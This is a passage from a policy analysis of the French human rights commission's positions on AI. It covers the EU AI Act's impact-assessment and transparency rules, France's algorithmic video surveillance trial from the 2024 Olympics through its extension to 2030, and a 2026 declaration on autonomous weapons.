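In November 2023, during the final negotiations on the AI Act, Equinet and ENNHRI, two European networks that represent more than 60 equality bodies and human rights institutions, also jointly called for these assessments. Their summary, *Ensuring strong equality and fundamental rights safeguards in the political agreement* (2023), asked negotiators to keep the European Parliament's proposal for assessments by public and private deployers, with input from equality bodies, human rights institutions and civil society. According to the article *Défenseur des droits et intelligence artificielle*, the Defender of Rights and the CNCDH stressed four points from the call, including a right for individuals and groups to seek redress.

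In the full statement on the CNCDH's website, Equinet and ENNHRI (2024) compared AI to products that pass safety checks during development but still injure people in use. Discrimination law applies to the organisation that uses a system, and equality bodies need evidence of the system's effects, which is hard to obtain when the system is opaque. Equinet and ENNHRI therefore also saw an assessment as a starting point for gathering that evidence. Access Now's *A civil society statement on fundamental rights* went further and called on deployers of high-risk systems to publish their assessments.

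The first objection is that assessments would take too much money and time. The commission's recommendation has no exemption for small organisations or simple systems, so a bakery that uses AI to plan shifts would have to write one. The opinion contains no estimate of the expense. An assessment of a harmless system might need only a page, but consultation also takes up the time of the people consulted, and a small anti-poverty association could not attend hundreds of meetings a year. Limiting the full procedure to systems that could do serious harm would meet much of this objection.

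The objection that assessments rest on self-declaration is harder to answer, because the organisation judging the risk usually already wants the system. Equinet and ENNHRI criticised a different rule, which let providers decide that their own systems were not high-risk, on the similar ground that it would encourage them to play down the dangers. Deployers have the same incentive. Outside input makes it harder to leave out an obvious problem, but neither the commission nor the two networks proposed giving an independent body the power to reject a bad assessment.

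### What the AI Act requires

EU negotiators reached a political agreement in December 2023, less than three weeks after the joint call. Article 27 requires a fundamental rights impact assessment, but from far fewer deployers than the CNCDH wanted. The duty covers high-risk systems used by public bodies and by private organisations that provide public services. It also covers any deployer that uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to set prices and assess risks in life and health insurance. Systems for critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply, are exempt. So are most private employers, even though recruitment software is high-risk.

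| Subject | AI Act | Starting date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Impact assessment | Article 27: certain deployers of high-risk systems, before first use | 2 December 2027 |
| Oversight | Article 26: deployers must monitor high-risk systems and assign competent, trained people to oversee them | 2 December 2027 |
| Notice of decisions | Article 26: deployers must tell people when a high-risk system makes or assists a decision about them | 2 December 2027 |
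| Notice of chatbots, deepfakes and emotion recognition | Article 50, with exceptions, including some for criminal investigations | 2 August 2026 |
| Explanation | Article 86: for decisions that rely on most high-risk systems and significantly affect a person | 2 August 2026 |

An Article 27 assessment must describe how and how often the deployer will use the system, whom it may affect, the specific risks, the human oversight and what the deployer will do if something goes wrong. It does not have to show that the system is necessary, although this was the question the commission most wanted organisations to answer before choosing AI. The GDPR's impact assessment covers necessity, but only for the processing of personal data. Article 27 also does not require consultation. A recital, which explains the law but creates no duty, says deployers could involve affected groups and independent experts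 where appropriate. The deployer must send the results to a market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act, but does not need its approval.

Article 26 requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, but it does not give them a say, which the commission had proposed. The AI Act also contains no general right to human review. Article 86 improves on French law by requiring private deployers such as banks to explain the system's role and the main elements of a decision. It does not cover ordinary social media feeds, because they are not on the high-risk list.

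The wording of the high-risk list also leaves room for the imaginary benefit office to argue that it needs no assessment. The list includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The office could say that it uses its score only to choose which files to check. That would be a poor argument, since the checks exist to reclaim money. Under the commission's approach it would not matter, because every deployer would have to make an assessment.

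Articles 26 and 27 were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council postponed them in July 2026 through the "digital omnibus", a package that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to simplify EU digital rules. The Parliament and Council cited late technical standards and a heavier compliance burden than expected. Deployers can now reuse relevant parts of their GDPR assessment, and the EU's AI Office must provide a questionnaire, possibly with an automated tool. This reduces the work, but staff could end up completing the assessment without much thought. The amendments also weakened a general duty on training. Organisations previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that staff had a sufficient understanding of AI, but now they only have to take measures to support its development.

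Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules begin are also exempt unless their design changes significantly. A bank, for example, could keep using an older credit-scoring system without meeting the new duties. Public authorities, including the police, must comply by August 2030 even if their systems haven't changed.

The postponement did not cover most of Article 50, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Providers of older systems that generate text, images, audio or video had until 2 December 2026 to mark their output as artificial. Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation, also kept its original date. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so it is unclear whether anyone can use that right before then.

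### Which French bodies can ask for documents

Article 77 of the AI Act gives certain public bodies access to documents that the Act requires organisations to keep. Member states had to name these bodies by 2 November 2024, according to the European Commission's *Article 77*. France chose the CNIL, the Defender of Rights and the DGCCRF (its consumer protection and competition directorate), as Bird & Bird reported in mid-2025, but not the CNCDH.

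The CNCDH's omission follows from the wording of Article 77, which covers bodies that supervise or enforce EU law on fundamental rights, while the CNCDH only advises. Ireland named its national human rights institution, the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission, as one of nine bodies, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Nine bodies to supervise EU’s AI Act*. But that institution also deals with equality law, which the Defender of Rights handles in France. The CNCDH would need different powers, and probably more staff, to make much use of documents obtained under Article 77.

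The original Article 77 let the named bodies request the documents directly. Under the 2026 amendments, they must ask the market surveillance authority, which has to obtain the documents from the provider or deployer if necessary, without undue delay. The bodies keep any powers they have under other laws to question organisations directly.

This arrangement depends on a market surveillance authority being in place, because without one the Defender of Rights has nobody to send an Article 77 request to. The French economy ministry published a draft list of 17 authorities in September 2025, but the government later withdrew the relevant provisions from a bill before parliament, according to *EU AI Act Implementation*, an analysis from early 2026. At the time of that analysis, France was more than five months past the EU deadline. By June 2026, only nine member states had designated all the required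 authorities, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

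## The French government's response and the Olympic camera law, 2022 to 2026

The best evidence of how the French government treated the commission's concerns is a bill it presented eight months after the 2022 opinion. The bill dealt with the 2024 Olympic and Paralympic Games in Paris, but its Article 7 also created a trial of algorithmic video surveillance, software that flags preset events in camera images. The trial was due to end on 31 March 2025, but Parliament has extended it to the end of 2030.

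### Facial recognition

The commission wanted to ban nearly all remote biometric identification in public places, and the Olympic bill did not permit it. The camera software may not use facial recognition, any other biometric identification system or biometric data, according to *Loi du 19 mai 2023 jeux olympiques et paralympiques* (2023), a page from Vie publique, the government's public information service.

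The Senate wanted to go further and, after publishing a report on facial recognition in 2022, adopted a separate bill to test biometric recognition in public places. That bill could have become the national law that the AI Act requires for real-time identification, but in June 2024 the CNCDH noted that the law committee of the National Assembly, the lower house, had still not put it on the agenda.

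Police may have used the technology despite the ban. In November 2023 the news site Disclose reported that the national police were illegally using Israeli facial recognition software. The interior minister announced an inquiry and promised its findings within three months, but according to the commission, the authorities had released no information about it seven months later. A legal ban protects people only if someone checks which software the police have installed, and the second half of the commission's June 2024 opinion covers such checks.

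### How the camera law passed

The sports minister presented the Olympic bill on 22 December 2022, and the Senate passed it on 31 January 2023. The National Assembly began debating it on 20 March under an accelerated procedure, as the Assemblée nationale's *Deuxième séance du lundi 20 mars 2023* (2023) records. That month, 38 organisations asked deputies to reject Article 7. In Human Rights Watch's *Civil society public letter on the proposed French law* (2023), the group's technology director warned that the article would increase the risk of racial discrimination by police and make exceptional surveillance powers seem normal.

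The commission's president, Jean-Marie Burguburu, also wrote to the National Assembly to express deep concern. The CNCDH's press release *Surveillance vidéo de l'espace public* (2024) dates this letter 14 February 2024, but the year is probably a misprint for 2023. The press release describes a letter about the bill, which had already been law for nine months by February 2024. In February 2023, the Senate had just voted on it and the Assembly's debate was five weeks away.

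Besides the shortage of staff to watch the cameras, supporters of the trial could point to its legal limits. The law allowed the software only to prevent terrorist attacks and serious threats to people's safety, kept a human in charge and required an evaluation. The Games also faced a real threat. An Assemblée nationale document on a later Olympic bill lists sabotage when the flame arrived in Marseille and on several high-speed railway lines the night before the opening ceremony. But the railway attacks are a poor argument for this technology, because cameras at venues and stations do little to protect hundreds of kilometres of open track.

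Parliament gave the bill its final approval on 11 and 12 April 2023. Left-wing and green deputies then referred it to the Constitutional Council (Panot and Chatelain, 2023, *Recours au Conseil constitutionnel sur le projet de loi*). La Quadrature du Net (2023) reports that it and four other associations sent the Council their own arguments against the camera article, by then Article 10. The Council upheld the article on 17 May with reservations of interpretation, meaning that it is constitutional only if the authorities read it as the Council directs. The press release on the Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2023-850 DC du 17 mai 2023* (2023) mentions such reservations for both the cameras and genetic tests for doping. The bill became law on 19 May.

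### How the system works

Private companies make the software. The state chose them in January 2024, and police and transport operators began using the software that March at concerts and sports events. The companies train it on earlier camera footage to recognise a given kind of event. The law requires the training data to be relevant, adequate and representative.

The prefect, who represents the state in a department, must authorise each use of the software in advance for a particular event. The software can then analyse images from fixed cameras and drones in real time. For example, if a traveller leaves a suitcase on a station platform near a stadium, the software detects the unattended object and alerts the control room. An operator looks at the image and decides whether to send a patrol. The software records the alert, and staff must note in a register what they did about it.

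A decree of 28 August 2023 lists the eight events that the software may flag. The dangers and harmless causes in this table are illustrations and do not come from the decree.

| Event | Possible danger | Possible harmless cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Abandoned object | A bomb | A forgotten suitcase |
| Presence or use of a weapon | An armed attack | A toy gun |
| Person or vehicle going against the usual direction | A car driving at a crowd | Someone going back for a lost glove |
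| Person or vehicle in a prohibited or sensitive area | An intruder on the tracks | A maintenance worker |
| Person on the ground after a fall | A heart attack | Someone who has tripped and is laughing about it |
| Crowd movement | Panic | Fans running towards the stage |
| Too many people in one place | A crush | A slow but orderly queue |
| Start of a fire | A burning building | Smoke from a food stall |

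### The June 2024 opinion

In 2022 the commission left particular uses of AI for later opinions. It took up the cameras on its own initiative and adopted its opinion unanimously on 20 June 2024, about a month before the Games. This time it heard two makers of video-analysis software, Wintics and XXII, as well as researchers, a member of parliament and La Quadrature du Net.

The CNCDH agreed with the CNIL that it makes no sense to judge all such systems alike. Software that follows a person from camera to camera threatens freedom far more than software that detects a fire. The commission had no concerns about some of the eight events, but it objected to the alerts for walking against the flow and for crowd density.

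It thought that an alert for walking the "wrong" way treats unusual behaviour as suspicious and could lead police to stop people for no good reason. That criticism is fair for an open square, but in a narrow tunnel after a match, people pushing in opposite directions can cause a crush, and a car heading the wrong way towards a crowd is dangerous. The decree should at least have treated vehicles and pedestrians separately.

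The commission objected to the density alert because nobody knew what threshold operators would use. This objection is weaker, since overcrowding can kill people and software can estimate how full a place is without identifying anyone there. The authorities could meet the objection by publishing the threshold.

#### Bias

The law required companies to prevent bias, but the commission considered this safeguard unworkable. Software that learns from selected images may associate risk with a detail that happens to recur in them, such as a hood. The commission thought it almost impossible to find such associations inside a trained model, and said the CNIL lacked the means to check for them. Operators could also discriminate through their settings, for example by searching for a type of vehicle that a particular group tends to use.

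The commission accepted that discrimination might still show up in the results, and wanted every user of the software to look for it. This makes the problem more manageable than its remarks on the model suggest. A tester could film people in different clothes doing the same thing and compare how often the software raises an alert. A difference would be enough to justify switching the software off, even though the test would not explain it. The test matters less for events such as an abandoned bag, which have little to do with what anyone is wearing.

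#### Operators who follow alerts

Under the law, the software only draws attention to events and remains under human control at all times. The commission doubted that this control would work, because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. It added that recording operators' decisions makes the problem worse. An operator who ignores an alert leaves a record of it and will be blamed if the alert turns out to be right, so sending a patrol is the safer choice. The operator then follows the software's alerts instead of checking them.

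This is a good argument, but the records are also the only way to learn how many alerts were false, and the commission admitted that they were useful in a trial. One solution would be to show the records to evaluators but not to the operators' managers. The commission was less specific. It recommended training in how the software works and "reflection" on how to guarantee operators' autonomy.

#### Information and a local veto

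The commission reported that early public notices about the software were hard to read or find. It worried that people who knew from the news that "augmented" cameras were in use, but did not know what the cameras detected, would feel more closely watched. Clear signs explaining that the cameras do not recognise faces would therefore help both the authorities and the public.

Its boldest proposal was to strengthen the departmental video protection commissions, local bodies that review requests to install cameras. The prefect normally has to ask for their advice but can ignore it. The CNCDH wanted to give them a veto over new cameras and drones, though the prefect could challenge a veto in court. Each commission has four members: a judge, a mayor, someone from the chamber of commerce and an expert the prefect chooses. The CNCDH wanted to add a departmental councillor and have the Defender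 of Rights choose the expert. It also wanted the commissions to publish annual reports, partly because the Olympic law had abolished the government's duty to report on their work to the CNIL each year.

The veto would move some power from the prefect, who is responsible for public order, to people with less reason to favour more cameras. But as the CNCDH worded it, the veto covers only installing cameras and using drones, so a city could have added algorithmic software to its existing camera network without local approval.

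In its June 2024 opinion, the CNCDH joined the CNIL in asking for a democratic debate about the technology, but it did not call for an end to the trial.

### Did the cameras work?

The Olympic law created a committee to evaluate the trial and required a report to parliament by the end of 2024. During the committee's work, the Defender of Rights warned it that people could not in practice challenge the prefects' orders before an urgent-applications judge, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement n° CL54*. A challenge would be of little use if the event ended before a judge could hear it.

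The evaluation committee's report appeared in January 2025. The CNCDH discussed it that October in *Les libertés à l'épreuve des grands événements* (2025), an opinion on the Games. The commission wrote that the committee, the deputies and the senators who examined the trial all agreed that the software had made no significant contribution to the security of the Games. The committee left the decision to abandon the technology or make it permanent to politicians.

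To support its reading, the commission cited the committee's statement that the trial could "in no way" settle the general value of AI in video surveillance. That means the trial was inconclusive, not that the software was useless, and an inconclusive trial can be a reason to run a better one. Separate results for each type of event would also be more helpful than an overall verdict, since the same software might detect intruders well and falls badly. This fits the commission's own preference for judging systems case by case.

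Parliament was much more positive about Olympic security as a whole. A Senate report called it an "undeniable success", and a report by deputies in March 2025 called it a "security success". In October 2024 the prime minister had already promised to extend the methods used at the Games to other settings. But the cameras were a small part of those methods. The authorities carried out 1,204,650 background checks connected with the Games between January 2022 and September 2024, and issued 547 orders restricting the movements of people they considered dangerous during the event. They also deployed very large numbers of police. The absence of a serious attack is therefore almost no evidence of how well the software worked.

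The commission had other objections to the word "success". It said that some people had suffered restrictions because of their religion, origin or political activity, and that UN human rights experts had asked France in February 2025 for an independent review of the security measures. France had not replied by October.

Deputies and senators nevertheless recommended continuing the trial to learn more about whether the software was effective. In the law committee of the Assemblée nationale, one speaker said the 2023 law had been adopted too late to leave enough time to test the cameras. This is the best argument for an extension, but it would be more convincing if supporters had also said in advance what result would lead them to abandon the technology.

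### The extensions

The trial's legal basis expired on 31 March 2025. Parliament had tried to extend it with an amendment to a transport security bill, but on 24 April the Constitutional Council found that the amendment had no link, even an indirect one, to the original bill. The ruling concerned parliamentary procedure, so it did not prevent the government from trying again. La Quadrature du Net (2025) cited the ruling when it challenged a different law.

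#### The 2030 Winter Games law

The government next put the extension into a bill for the 2030 Winter Games in the French Alps. The new end date was 31 December 2027, more than two years before those Games. The speaker who wanted more time for testing had noticed this gap but defended the extension, arguing that a trial should not go on forever.

In its October 2025 opinion, the CNCDH went further than it had the year before and asked parliament not to extend the trial, at least in its existing form. It argued that the software makes surveillance of public space more systematic and intense and takes away people's anonymity there. It would still accept tests for detecting fires or protecting critical infrastructure, which have little effect on people's rights. This was a reasonable compromise because it would have kept the least intrusive uses and produced evidence about them.

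Others drew on the opinion, though not always to argue about the cameras. In a note on the bill, the LDH (2025) quoted it to oppose new powers for private security guards. *Amendement n° CL7* (Allemand, Saulignac and colleagues, 2025) would have removed the camera article, but a National Assembly committee rejected it. Deputies from La France insoumise, a left-wing party, proposed that prefects publish their orders at least a month in advance so that people could challenge them in time. This would be easy for a concert planned a year ahead, but not for an event called at short notice.

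The argument continued in the full chamber, where an opponent of the extension said that some towns were already using such software illegally and that the companies writing the algorithms were under no real public control, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Deuxième séance du mercredi 17 décembre 2025* (2025). The Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'organisation des jeux Olympiques et Paralympiques* (2026) records that the Senate approved the final text on 5 February 2026. The extension to the end of 2027 took effect, but within months the government wanted a longer one.

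#### The RIPOST law

The longer extension was in a public order bill known as RIPOST, which also increased penalties for illegal raves and dangerous driving. In June 2026 the Assembly's law committee deleted the camera article by adopting identical amendments from two groups on the left, *Amendement n°CL513* (K/Bidi and Faucillon, 2026) and *Amendement n°CL318* (Vicot, Saulignac and colleagues, 2026). On 2 July the government proposed restoring the article, and the full Assembly agreed.

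In the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement n°907* (2026), the government said it wanted to test the software more often and in more varied settings, so that the final evaluation would have more evidence. The trial would run until 31 December 2030 and cover events other than sport, leisure and culture, such as an international summit, as well as places permanently exposed to serious risks, such as a tourist site. The interior minister would draw up the list of these places.

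More varied tests would produce better evidence, but the change also brings the trial closer to what the commission feared in its 2020 opinion on drones. The original law covered only sporting, recreational and cultural events, whereas the wording the Assembly approved in July covers any event particularly exposed because of its size or circumstances. This does not exclude a large political demonstration. The minister responsible for the police also controls the list of places, and the departmental commissions cannot veto it.

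The Constitutional Council upheld most of the RIPOST law on 14 August, according to RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026). The government then published it in the *Journal officiel*, according to Banque des Territoires' *Rodéos, mortiers, protoxyde d'azote, rave parties… la loi Ripost est promulguée* (2026). The camera provision is now Article 50. According to La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), authorities can authorise the software for up to three months at a time and renew the authorisation for as long as the threat lasts. The Assembly's July version would have let a permanently exposed site use the software for as long as its cameras were authorised.

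La Quadrature du Net, which campaigns against the technology, calls this a strategy of small steps towards permanent use. The dates support that description, since a trial meant to last less than two years will now last more than seven. When the association published its analysis in September 2026, the minister's list had not appeared, and it was unclear whether the evaluation committee would continue. Without an evaluation, the government would lose its main reason for extending the trial.

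Parliament did refuse one expansion. The National Assembly had passed a separate bill to test anti-theft software in shops until the end of 2027. The bill progressed slowly, so a deputy tried to add its contents to RIPOST, but the joint committee of both chambers removed them. Shops still use such software widely, according to La Quadrature du Net, although the CNIL and the Council of State, the highest administrative court, have found it illegal.

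### Autonomous weapons

The CNCDH's most recent work on AI is a declaration on autonomous weapons systems, adopted on 10 November 2026. The commission is also France's national body for implementing international humanitarian law, the rules that limit how states fight. In the declaration, it called on France to press for a binding protocol on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and incendiary devices, and recommended what the protocol should contain.

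The declaration came just before the treaty's review conference that month, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also saw as an opportunity. The ICRC (2026) pointed out that an earlier protocol to the treaty had banned blinding laser weapons before they were widely used, and argued that autonomous weapons would be much harder to control once armies had deployed them on a large scale. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because a blinding laser has one obvious and repugnant purpose, while autonomy can be added to almost any weapon.

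On 21 November, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to draft them. The commission's central demand was that such rules be binding, but the governments did not decide whether they would be.
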